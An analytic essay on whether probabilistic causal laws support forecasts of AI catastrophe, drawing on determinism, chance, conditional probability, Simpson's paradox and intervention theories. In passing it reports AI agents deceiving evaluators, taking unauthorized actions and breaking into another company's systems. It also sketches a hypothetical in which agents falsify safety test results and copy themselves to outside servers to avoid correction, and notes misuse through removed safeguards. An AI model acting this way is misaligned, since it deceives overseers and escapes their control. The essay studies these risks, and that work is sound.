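# Whether probabilistic causal laws can ground predictions of catastrophic AI outcomes

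## The argument to be tested

Most arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may end in catastrophe rest on a conditional claim that disaster becomes likely if companies build systems of a certain kind, or release them under certain conditions. This is a probabilistic causal law, a general claim that bringing about one condition changes the probability of an effect, given stated background conditions. "Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer" is a familiar example. It is less clear how much anyone can infer from such a law about what will happen.

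A claim that disaster is likely can be meaningful even though governments and companies still have choices to make and chance may play a part. But the causal relation alone does not show that disaster is coming. Similarly, a doctor knows that smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people do, even though she cannot name the patients who will fall ill and may have no view on determinism (the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature allow only one future). She also knows that she cannot infer from this whether the teenager in her waiting room will ever smoke.

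Events in 2026 have given the question some urgency. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now take on longer work. In February, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online. Informed people still disagree widely about where this leads. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher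 Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, while some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report* find any such outcome implausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers would slow or stop work on the most capable systems.

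### The argument in numbered form

Stripped down, the reasoning goes like this:

(1) If condition C holds, catastrophe K is probable.

(2) C will probably hold.

(3) So K is probable.

C stands for a set of circumstances, such as companies having deployed very capable AI agents whose goals conflict with what people want. K stands for the disaster.

Published versions differ mainly in how many steps they divide the argument into. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two premises, in the reverse order: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Svarc's commentary on that paper, *Defending Alignment*, explicitly states the conclusion that AI systems will destroy humanity.

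*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a longer version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in order to criticize it. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build aligned agents, whose goals fit what people intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways, the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The first three steps are, in effect, a case for premise (2), because they explain how C would come about. The last three lead from C to K, as premise (1) does.

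Carlsmith also makes each step conditional on the steps before it, but Thorstad drops these conditions in his restatement. They matter when assigning probabilities to the steps, because the probability that misaligned agents will seek power, given that companies have deployed such agents, may be high even if the probability that anyone deploys them is low.

*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) concludes unconditionally that AI will lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2100. Three of its four premises argue that C will come about (powerful AI is feasible, someone will build it, and some of it will be misaligned), so the paper doesn't make the second mistake of inferring a coming disaster from a causal relation alone. But because the conclusion is stated simply as "will", the reader still has to work out how much doubt the four premises together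 leave.

The premises are worth writing down because people often leave them out. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, found that 76% of the speakers' conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, a larger share than for any other kind except value judgments.

### What K covers, and two routes to it

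Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define a catastrophe as a case in which AI systems kill millions of people or more. K in the argument above also includes deaths on that scale that people cause using AI, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity even if nobody dies.

Extinction is the narrowest form of K. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of every living human, so an event that killed billions but left survivors would not count. The paper defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of all meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, with no realistic way to regain it. People might still be numerous and well off. The paper also describes a third outcome, an irreversible collapse in which people survive but can never rebuild an adequate civilization.

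Claims about economic collapse, millions of deaths and human extinction each need their own evidence. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so wrecking the global economy would not kill everyone without some further mechanism. Even if an argument makes the deaths of millions probable, extinction may remain improbable, so readers should object when the premises are about "catastrophe" and the conclusion is about "extinction".

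Loss of control and misuse are routes by which K might come about. Neither is itself a form of K.

*Loss of control* occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Suppose a company hands most of its research to a large group of agents. Training has given them unintended goals, and the next round of corrections would interfere with those goals. The agents falsify the test results that staff rely on and copy themselves onto outside servers. By the time anyone notices, switching off the company's machines no longer stops them.

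Other people use "loss of control" differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, applies it to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use it for a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people much freedom in their private lives, and they do not count this as an existential risk. So the fact that loss of control "has already happened" in Russell's sense does not show that it has happened in the sense that matters for K.

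*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause large-scale harm. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) lists bioterrorism and the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents among its examples of malicious use. Suppose a small group wants to kill as many people as it can but lacks the training to make a deadly pathogen. It obtains a capable model, removes the safeguards, and gets the help a trained biologist could have given. An epidemic follows. The model doesn't need goals of its own for this to happen, and it may have worked exactly as its makers designed it to. If "aligned" means that AI systems do what their users want, evidence that they are well aligned would therefore do little to rule out misuse.

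### Conditional probability, from a count of cases

A made-up example illustrates the role of "if" in premise (1). Engineers find cracks in 20 of a region's 100 old dams. Over the next ten years, 12 of the cracked dams and 4 of the other 80 fail.

| | Failed | Held | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cracked | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| All dams | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The conditional probability of failure given a crack is the share of cracked dams that fail: 12 out of 20, or 60%. In general, for any condition C that has some chance of holding,

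P(K | C) = P(K and C) / P(C),

where the upright bar means "given". Here that is 0.12 divided by 0.20, which again makes 0.60. The overall probability of failure is a different number, 16 out of 100. The order around the bar matters too: the probability that a dam had a crack, given that it failed, is 12 out of 16, or 75%.

This table illustrates both of the opening mistakes. The engineers could not say in advance which dams would fail, but anyone with similar figures from earlier decades would be foolish to ignore a crack. Failure is improbable for a dam known only to be one of the hundred, even though it is probable for a dam with a crack.

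The table's count of cases does not show that cracks cause failures. Bad concrete might cause both, in which case filling the cracks would not prevent failures. Premise (1) is a causal claim, so it needs more support than a count can give.

A *conditional prediction* gives the probability of an outcome if a named condition holds, such as "if this dam has a crack, the probability that it fails within ten years is 60%." A *forecast* gives the probability of an outcome all things considered, with no "if", such as "the probability that this dam fails within ten years is 16%." Forecasts still depend on evidence. If an inspector finds a crack in the dam, the forecast rises from 16% to 60%, while the conditional prediction does not change.

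*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reproduces a question that experts answered in a 2023 survey, about how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a comparably lasting and severe disempowerment. To answer it, respondents have to make a forecast, judging for themselves what people will build and how others will react. Sienicki and Sienicki instead define the probability of extinction given that a specified hazardous process is under way. They decline to put a number on it and warn readers against taking such scenarios for established forecasts.

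People with opposite opinions can also make the same forecast. Suppose Ann thinks that extremely powerful AI is 90% likely to be built and, if built, 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, while Ben thinks that it is 10% likely to be built and, if built, 90% likely to cause one. If nothing else could cause a catastrophe, both should forecast it at 9%. Yet they disagree about nearly everything relevant to deciding what to do. Ben has strong reason to support a ban on building such systems, and Ann has much less.

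Different evidence also tests the two kinds of statement. Suppose governments ban the dangerous systems and a century passes without disaster. That century is evidence against a forecast that catastrophe was 90% likely, but not against the claim that it was 90% likely if companies built the systems, because nobody built them.

### Where doubt attaches

Most doubts about premise (1) concern a causal relation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe two ways the premise could fail, which they call survival stories. In one, extremely powerful AI systems exist but have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. In the other, people reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals. Thorstad makes the related point that even if power would help an agent reach almost any goal, it does not follow that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. No experiment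 could settle the other kind of doubt. Thorstad notes that some philosophers deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe, for instance because our successors might be wiser and more numerous.

Premise (2) concerns what people will be able to do and what they will choose to do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also give two survival stories for this premise, in which the science proves too hard or humanity bans the research. How plausible these stories are depends heavily on the deadline. Carlsmith's is 2070 and Dung's is 2100, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow a few thousand years. It is much easier to believe that a technical obstacle will last fifty years than three thousand, so (2) is too vague to assess unless it specifies a deadline.

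How plausible each premise is depends on how much goes into C, and making one easier to defend can make the other harder. Bengio and colleagues list three factors that would allow a loss of control: AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control, they have a propensity to use those capabilities in that way, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. If C includes all three, premise (1) is nearly a truism and the whole dispute is about premise (2). If C includes only the capabilities, (2) is easier to defend but (1) becomes a much stronger claim. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define "extremely powerful" systems as those with the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, which already puts part of the danger into C. That is legitimate, but C has to stay the same in both premises, since either one can be made to look safe by choosing C to suit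 it. Someone who defends (1) by imagining systems far beyond human ability, and (2) by pointing to steady progress in programming tools, is using two different versions of C and has not supported both premises for either.

In the form Svarc writes out, without "probably" in any line, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If "probably" is added to each line, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. Take "probable" to mean more likely than not, and imagine 100 equally likely futures. C holds in 70 of them, and K follows in 70% of those, which makes 49. Both premises are true, but K through C is slightly less likely than not. If the two probabilities are equal, each has to be about 71% before their product passes one half. K might also come about in some of the 30 futures where C fails, which neither premise covers, just as 4 of the sound dams gave way. Two such futures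 would be enough to make the conclusion true.

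## Determinism, chance and predictability

Imagining 100 equally likely futures seems to assume that more than one future is possible. If determinism is true, only one is, so a determinist might object that premise (1) describes nothing real when it refers to probability. Another objection might be that the future is open, so nobody can say anything about it in advance.

An objector who thinks the future is settled must assume that determinism rules out *chance*, meaning a probability that belongs to the world or to a process rather than to someone's state of belief. An objector who thinks the future is open must assume that *predictability* requires determinism. Predictability is the degree to which a given observer, with given data and means, can say in advance what will happen. Philosophers still dispute whether determinism rules out chance, but few now think that prediction requires determinism.

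### Laplace's demon

According to Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism requires that the world has an exact state at every moment, that the laws of nature hold everywhere and always, and that the laws and the state at one moment logically entail every later state. *Kinds of Determinism in Science* (Maar, 2019) quotes an equivalent definition by the philosopher David Lewis in terms of possible worlds (complete ways that things could go). If two worlds obey the same deterministic laws and match for any stretch of time, they match for all time.

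Under determinism, the state that fixes later events has to be the state of the whole world. Hoefer imagines a woman who looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the star's light was still far outside the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that time would not have entailed her decision. No forecaster has ever had a complete description of the whole world.

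In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could calculate the whole past and future from them. Determinism is easily confused with predictability because this "demon" could predict everything if determinism were true. Karl Popper defined determinism as predictability as late as 1982.

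But Maar points out that, besides determinism, the demon needs knowledge of the laws, complete information about the state of the world, and the ability to do the calculation. He follows the philosopher John Earman, who calls determinism a doctrine about how the world evolves and predictability a doctrine about what someone can infer. Allori and Bricmont (2025) remark in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* that the planets obeyed the law of gravitation long before anyone knew it. Hoefer adds that no intelligence that is itself part of the world could have enough computing power to predict the world's whole future. Conversely, parts of a world without determinism could be highly predictable. Hoefer concludes that for human predictors, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all".

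People also confuse determinism with *fatalism*, the thesis that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Suppose a patient is going to recover because her doctor will prescribe an antibiotic. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century ago entailed both the prescription and the recovery. It does not follow that she would have recovered without the drug. If the patient is a fatalist, she thinks she will live or die whether or not she sees the doctor, so she has no reason to make the appointment. A determinist has the same reason to make it as anyone else, because the appointment is one of the causes of the recovery. The forecast of her recovery does not depend on whether she chooses freely, which is a separate dispute.

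### A chaotic rule and a million atoms

Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) produces a sequence. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. The rule involves no chance, so the starting number determines the whole sequence. A second sequence that starts from 0.300001 still differs from the first by less than a thousandth after ten steps, but after twenty, one is at about 0.94 and the other at about 0.03.

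To see why, picture x as the height above the ground of a mark on the rim of a wheel one metre across. If the mark has turned through an angle φ from the bottom, then

x = (1 − cos φ) / 2,

and a little trigonometry shows that replacing x with 4x(1 − x) doubles φ. It also doubles any error in φ. Twenty doublings multiply an error by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so an error of a millionth of a turn grows to about a whole turn and the mark could be anywhere. Better instruments help less than one might hope, because seeing another twenty steps ahead takes measurements a million times more precise.

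Yet we can easily predict how often x will be small. From almost every starting point, the angles spread evenly around the rim in the long run. (One exception is a sequence that starts at exactly 0.75, which stays there for ever.) The part of the rim less than 0.1 metres above the ground spans about 73.7 of its 360 degrees, so about 20.5% of the values will be below 0.1. We can therefore predict with confidence that about 205 of the first thousand values will be below 0.1, even if we can't predict whether the thousandth will be.

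Mathematicians call systems like this chaotic. Weather is the usual example outside mathematics. Allori and Bricmont mention billiards as another, because a tiny difference in where the cue strikes can decide whether a ball goes into a pocket.

Radioactive atoms are unpredictable for a different reason, at least on the usual reading of quantum mechanics. On that reading, as Hoefer explains, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom leaves open when it will decay. Each atom simply has a probability of one half of decaying within one half-life. If a million atoms decay independently, the expected number of decays in that time is 500,000, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the expected number) of

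√(1,000,000 × ½ × ½) = 500.

About 95% of the time, the number of atoms that decay will fall between 499,000 and 501,000. A physicist can therefore predict that number to within 0.2% without knowing which atoms will decay.

Physicists can accurately predict how many of a million radium atoms will decay within one half-life because there are many atoms and they decay independently. If a single hidden switch made either all of them decay or none, with equal probability, the expected number would still be 500,000, but the actual count would be zero or a million. A catastrophe that happens once or not at all is more like one atom than like a million. Nobody can say whether it will happen, but that is no evidence against a probability of 50%, just as the unpredictability of a single atom's decay is no evidence against the half-life of radium. However, a physicist can check the half-life against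 a million atoms, while someone who forecasts a unique event needs other evidence for the probability.

The atoms may be deterministic after all. Allori and Bricmont defend a version of quantum mechanics, due to Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, in which particles always have definite positions and move according to deterministic laws. It makes the same predictions for laboratory experiments as the textbook version, including probabilistic ones, because measuring the positions more precisely would require an instrument that was not itself subject to the same uncertainty. Hoefer reports the serious criticism that nobody has yet extended the theory to cover all of modern particle physics. But a physicist can predict 500,000 decays without settling this debate.

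Older physics is less safely deterministic than its reputation suggests. John Norton described a ball resting on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow it to stay there for ever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment and in any direction, without anything having pushed it. (Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system.)

More observation would not necessarily show whether a process is deterministic. Hoefer considers a ball moving without friction on a billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. Its motion looks random to an observer who records only which quarter of the table it is in every thirty seconds, but not to one who records its position to within two centimetres ten times a second. Patrick Suppes argued from mathematical theorems that deterministic and chancy descriptions fit certain processes equally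 well, however long anyone observes them. Charlotte Werndl has studied how far this equivalence extends, and John Winnie disputes Suppes's conclusion. If it is this hard to tell whether a ball's motion is deterministic, a forecast about companies and governments should not depend on whether their behaviour is deterministic.

### What chance might be

On the *frequency* account, the chance of an outcome is the share of cases in which it occurs. The 60% for cracked dams was a frequency. The account makes it clear what counts as evidence, but it gives odd results when there are few cases. A coin tossed three times and then melted down cannot have landed heads half the time, though most people would still call it fair. The account is also no use for a kind of event that has never happened, since the share so far is zero and nobody takes that to prove that the event is impossible.

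*Propensity* accounts, which Popper did much to develop, treat chance as a tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. A single atom can then have a one-half chance of decaying within a given time even if it is the only one of its kind, so these accounts suit unique events much better than frequency accounts do. Critics usually object that "tendency" merely names what needed explaining. Propensity accounts also give no method for finding the value of a chance.

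*Deterministic Chance* (Glynn 2010) explains Lewis's *best-system* account, on which the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever system of statements best summarizes the entire history of the world, including the future. The best system has the best balance of simplicity, informativeness and fit, where a system fits better if it gives a higher probability to what actually happens. The chances are whatever that system's probabilistic laws make them. For example, a complete list of all coin tosses would be informative but far too long, whereas "each toss has a one-half chance of heads" is very short and fits the list well.

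On this account a unique event can have a chance, because the law that covers it also covers many other events. If an AI catastrophe has a chance in this sense, the chance presumably comes from regularities with many instances, such as how training shapes the behaviour of AI systems or how often institutions ignore warnings. A defender of premise (1) can then look for evidence about those regularities without having seen any catastrophes, but this helps only if the regularities exist and are strong enough to yield a number.

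### Can a deterministic world contain chances?

Everyone agrees that a chance of 0 or 1 is compatible with determinism. The dispute is about whether a deterministic world can also contain chances between 0 and 1, and Lewis thought it could not.

The best-known argument for this comes from Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, and it uses a principle of Lewis's about how chance should guide belief. Roughly, someone who knows that the chance of rain is 30%, and who knows nothing else about the rain except things that bear on its chance, should be 30% confident of rain. Lewis thought that facts about the past and about the laws of nature were always of that permissible kind. So let H be the complete history of the world up to now, L the laws, and A some later event. For any reasonable degree of confidence Cr,

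Cr(A | H and L) = the chance of A.

In a deterministic world, H and L together entail either that A will happen or that it won't, so the left side and the chance are both 1 or 0. Schaffer also argues that an event has some chance of happening only if it could happen given the same past and the same laws, and in a deterministic world only one outcome is possible. On this view, calling a coin toss 50% likely to land heads expresses ignorance of how the coin is moving.

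Glynn replies with the example of crossing two pea plants that each carry two different versions of the gene for shape and two different versions of the gene for colour. By Mendel's laws, the offspring has a one-quarter chance of inheriting a matching pair for both genes (½ × ½). Those laws could hold in a world whose particles all move deterministically. Glynn argues that they would also count as laws by Lewis's own standard, because peas don't appear in the laws of particle physics, and a summary of the world that includes genetics is much more informative than one that leaves it out. He concludes that chances are relative to a level of description, so the chance in this example is one quarter at the level of genes and 0 or 1 at the level of particles.

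Others reach similar conclusions in different ways. Barry Loewer appeals to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of heat and gases from probabilities over the states of huge numbers of particles. Dmitri Gallow derives chances of about one half for coins and roulette wheels by combining their physics with reasonable initial degrees of belief.

Schaffer replies that such probabilities still only measure ignorance of the particles. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, try to meet this objection with a formal model. A history is a path through the possible states of a system, and it is deterministic if only one continuation is possible at every moment. Their example has five histories that consist of exact numbers and never branch. When they round every number to the nearest integer, the five histories become identical up to the ninth moment and separate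 afterwards. Someone who knew the complete rounded history up to that moment would therefore still face five possible continuations, although the exact histories are deterministic.

List and Pivato also propose a test for when a probability reflects only ignorance. Someone watching a recording of an old football match may be two-thirds confident at half-time that her team will win. Complete information about football up to the present would remove her doubt, because the match is over, but it would not remove her doubt about tomorrow's match. They think bringing in the positions of particles here is a mistake, because it mixes two levels of description.

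This does not fully answer Schaffer. Laplace's demon could use what it knows about particles to bet on coins and never lose, so it is natural to say that the coin's chance was never really one half. But the model does explain why nobody but the demon could predict the tosses correctly more than half the time, however much they knew about coins.

The argument about AI mostly doesn't depend on whether Schaffer or Glynn is right. If Schaffer is right and the world is deterministic, a claim that K is 60% probable given C is about how confident people with certain evidence should be. If Glynn is right, the claim may also describe a chance that exists at the level of companies and computer programs. Someone without the demon's data should accept the same bets in either case.

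The dispute matters more for whether probabilistic laws can be causal. People ordinarily think causes raise the chances of their effects, and Glynn argues that this idea conflicts with chances of only 0 and 1. If a smoker is going to get lung cancer, and the chance of that was 1 all along, then smoking cannot have raised it. Anyone who thinks smoking raises the risk of cancer in a deterministic world therefore needs either higher-level chances or some other kind of probability for smoking to raise.

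### The open future

Suppose instead that determinism is false and the future is open. Aristotle discussed the statement "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" in *On Interpretation*. If the statement is already true or already false, it seems that the admirals can do nothing to affect whether there is a battle. On the traditional reading, Aristotle avoided this conclusion by holding that the statement is not yet true or false, although it is already true that there either will or won't be a battle.

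Many philosophers think a statement about the future can already be true without making the event inevitable. If "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true today, it is true *because* of what the admirals will do tomorrow. Its truth no more forces them to fight than an accurate diary forces its author to have done what she did. One can therefore hold that "there will be a catastrophe" is already true or false without being a fatalist.

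If Aristotle was right that "there will be a catastrophe" has no truth value yet, there is a simple argument that its probability can't be above zero. The probability of a statement is the probability that it is true, and this one is certainly not true yet, so its probability is zero. By the same reasoning, the probability of "there will not be a catastrophe" is also zero, even though the two probabilities should add up to one.

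The argument goes wrong by relying on whether the statement is true *now*. In List and Pivato's model, probabilities belong to sets of complete histories. Their toy universe contains a single particle on a line, which moves one place left or right at each step with equal probability. The chance that it will move right three times in a row is one eighth, because this is one of eight equally probable three-step continuations. The calculation doesn't require any of the eight to be the actual one already. In the same way, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be the total probability of the continuations in which one occurs. Similarly, a bet on the sea battle can have a fair price today, even though nobody can collect until tomorrow evening.

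So an open future is no obstacle to probability. In fact it is where chances between 0 and 1 are least controversial: Lewis and Schaffer deny that a deterministic world could contain them, but have no such objection when the laws leave several continuations possible. What an open future rules out is a chance of 1 for anything that could still go either way. (Popper had a separate argument, that no one can predict the growth of human knowledge, which would apply whether or not the future is open.)

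### "Determinism" in arguments about AI

In writing about AI, "determinism" usually means *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops along its own path and that society has to follow, whatever people choose. This view is closer to fatalism than to Laplace's causal determinism. Causal determinism doesn't imply it, because a world in which governments agree to stop building dangerous systems could be just as deterministic as one in which they never try.

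Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. They chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent people worried about extinction. MIRI is a research organization that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. They chose a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen to represent people who want faster progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute to represent critics of AI's present harms. Among other things, they examined whether each text presents AI development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency. They call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic" and attribute "a profound determinism" to it, but they also find forms of determinism in the other two texts.

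MIRI's *The Problem* predicts extinction if governments do not intervene to halt development. Its probability of "upward of 90%" is for a world without an aggressive policy response in the near term, and one of its sections is headed "Catastrophe can be averted via a sufficiently aggressive policy response". The prediction is therefore not fatalistic, since a fatalist would have to think that the catastrophe will come whatever people do. It does not rely on causal determinism either. A probability of 90% leaves room for other outcomes, and MIRI considers it impossible at present to predict in detail what a superintelligent system would do.

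Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI's warning is conditional, since MIRI sees a narrow window for intervention. They object that all three camps treat the future as predetermined *unless* people adopt the camp's preferred remedy. But by that standard, an engineer who warns that a cracked dam will probably fail unless someone repairs it is a determinist. She is asking people to exercise their agency, so if her warning is wrong, it is because she has overestimated the danger of such cracks.

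They also use the word "determinism" very broadly. They find "a subtle determinism" in the European Union's AI Act because it assumes that regulators can identify risks in advance and that those risks will stay the same in different settings, which is an assumption about predictability. They call a 2023 American executive order deterministic because it set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and so, in their view, treats more computation as meaning more capability and more danger, which is an assumption about causes. Either assumption could be true or false whether or not the world is deterministic.

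Oldenburg and Papyshev make a better criticism of MIRI when they object that its text reduces the options to a global halt or extinction. This is largely fair. MIRI sometimes drops the probability, as in "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), and it considers remedies short of a halt inadequate. It is also pessimistic about whether the world will delay in time, which is a view about premise (2). All this makes the warning a very strong conditional claim, but not a fatalistic one. A critic could attack it by showing that some safeguard short of a halt would probably work, or that systems built with present methods would be less dangerous than MIRI supposes.

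## What a probabilistic causal law says

In their warnings, MIRI and the engineer both claim that one thing makes another probable. Philosophers' usual example of a cause that only makes its effect more probable is smoking, which causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. David Hume wrote in 1748 that effects always follow their causes, and by that standard smoking wouldn't count as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives two reasons why an effect may fail to follow. First, circumstances differ, since some smokers have a genetic susceptibility that others lack. Second, if determinism is false, perhaps nothing guarantees the disease in anyone.

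Theories of probabilistic causation therefore begin with a weaker condition. C raises the probability of E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not C).

The law that smoking raises the probability of lung cancer is consistent with some smokers reaching ninety in good health and some non-smokers getting the disease. Among the hundred dams, 60% of those with cracks failed, compared with 5% of those without, so a crack raised the probability of failure.

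But the condition can't define causation by itself, because whenever C raises the probability of E, E also raises the probability of C. The dams that failed were much more likely than the others to have had a crack, yet the failures did not cause cracks that engineers had found years earlier.

### Common causes

A worse problem is that C may raise the probability of E only because the two share a cause, such as bad concrete. Hitchcock gives the example of coughing in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* People who cough are more likely than others to get lung cancer, because more of them smoke, but cough medicine would not protect them.

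Hans Reichenbach, in a book that appeared in 1956 after his death, and Patrick Suppes, in 1970, proposed the same repair. A factor B *screens off* C from E if C makes no further difference to the probability of E once B is given:

P(E | C and B) = P(E | B).

Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, whether or not they cough, and that 60% of coughers smoke but only 20% of non-coughers do. Then 6.4% of coughers get lung cancer (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%), compared with 2.8% of non-coughers. But among smokers, coughers and non-coughers get cancer at the same rate, and the same is true among non-smokers, so smoking screens off coughing from cancer.

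For Reichenbach and Suppes, C causes E if C happens before E and raises its probability, and nothing that happens before C or at the same time as C screens C off from E. They had to exclude later factors because the intermediate steps in a causal process also screen off a cause from its effect. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, it makes no further difference to the probability of cancer among people with the same amount of tar, but it is still a cause.

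The same problem could easily arise with AI. If companies that run more safety tests also have serious incidents more often, we can't tell from the incident counts alone whether the tests are doing harm or whether companies with more capable models both run more tests and have more incidents.

### Simpson's paradox in Whickham

Common causes can also make a harmful thing look beneficial. Researchers interviewed women in the English town of Whickham between 1972 and 1974 and checked twenty years later which of them had died. 24% of the smokers had died, compared with 31% of the non-smokers, according to the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's account, which Hanley (2022) reproduces in *Confounding and Standardization*.

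The counts in *Whickham data* make it possible to compare women of similar ages.

| Age at interview | Smokers who died | Non-smokers who died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–44 | 19 of 288 (6.6%) | 13 of 340 (3.8%) |
| 45–64 | 78 of 245 (31.8%) | 52 of 199 (26.1%) |
| 65 and over | 42 of 49 (85.7%) | 165 of 193 (85.5%) |
| All women | 139 of 582 (23.9%) | 230 of 732 (31.4%) |

Smokers were more likely to die in every row except the last, although the rates in the oldest group are nearly equal. Few women smoked when the oldest of these women were growing up, so about one non-smoker in four was 65 or over, compared with one smoker in twelve. The last row therefore mostly compares older women with younger ones.

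This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in every subgroup. It arises here because each percentage in the last row is a weighted average of the three above it, and the weights are different for smokers and non-smokers. No reversal can occur unless the factor that divides the population (here, age) is correlated with the supposed cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021).

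The remedy is to use the same weights for both. Of all 1,314 women, 47.8% were in the youngest group, 33.8% in the middle one and 18.4% in the oldest. With these weights, the risk of death is

0.478 × 6.6% + 0.338 × 31.8% + 0.184 × 85.7% = 29.7%

for smokers, and the same sum for non-smokers gives 26.4%. Smoking now goes with a risk 3.3 percentage points higher, instead of 7.5 points lower.

The Whickham figures are weak evidence about smoking. *Whickham data* gives an age-adjusted odds ratio (the smokers' odds of dying divided by the non-smokers') of 1.25. Its confidence interval, 0.90 to 1.73, includes 1, which would mean no difference. In the table that Hanley reproduces, which uses seven narrower age bands, smokers aged 25 to 34 died at a lower rate than non-smokers, though only eight women in that band died. The case against smoking rests on much larger studies, in which smokers who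 never quit died about ten years younger than people who never smoked.

### Holding background conditions fixed

Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms pointed out around 1980 that reversals like this one defeat the definition that Reichenbach and Suppes had given. Smoking could be a cause of death in a town where smokers die less often than other people. Cartwright proposed instead that C causes E if and only if

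P(E | C and B) > P(E | not C and B)

for every set of background conditions B, meaning the other causally relevant circumstances. Each B settles whether every other cause of E is present or absent, apart from those that C itself brings about. The tar in a smoker's lungs is therefore not part of B.

Anyone who uses this definition must already know a good deal about what causes what. Reichenbach and Suppes hoped to define causation using only probabilities and times, but few philosophers now think this can work.

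Cartwright's requirement that C raise the probability of E in every set of background conditions is also very demanding. John Dupré imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. If doctors discovered such a gene, they would presumably still say that smoking causes lung cancer. Dupré therefore required only that C raise the probability of E on average, weighting each set of background conditions by how common it is. Ellery Eells kept the stricter requirement but made causal claims relative to a population, so that smoking would be a "mixed" cause of cancer among people in general and a positive cause among people without the gene.

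The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a dispute about how to use the word "cause", which seems right. The dispute still matters for prediction, because an average holds only while the mix of background conditions stays the same. Suppose publishing a powerful model makes attacks more likely in countries with weak computer security and less likely in countries where defenders use the model to find and fix flaws. The average effect might be harmful today, but it would be a poor predictor of the effect in a decade when most countries had good defences.

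### Interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward explain causation in terms of *interventions*. An intervention changes one factor from outside the system, overriding that factor's usual causes. Pearl writes P(E | do(C)) for the probability of E when an intervention brings about C, and P(E | C) for the probability of E given that C has been observed. Observing a falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but forcing the mercury down by hand does not. Woodward holds that C causes E if some ideal intervention on C would change E or its probability.

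Randomized trials are interventions of this kind. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the patients' age and wealth can't influence who takes it. Nobody randomized the women of Whickham, but the weighted average above is an instance of a formula of Pearl's that can sometimes stand in for an experiment:

P(E | do(C)) = the sum, over all B, of P(E | C and B) × P(B).

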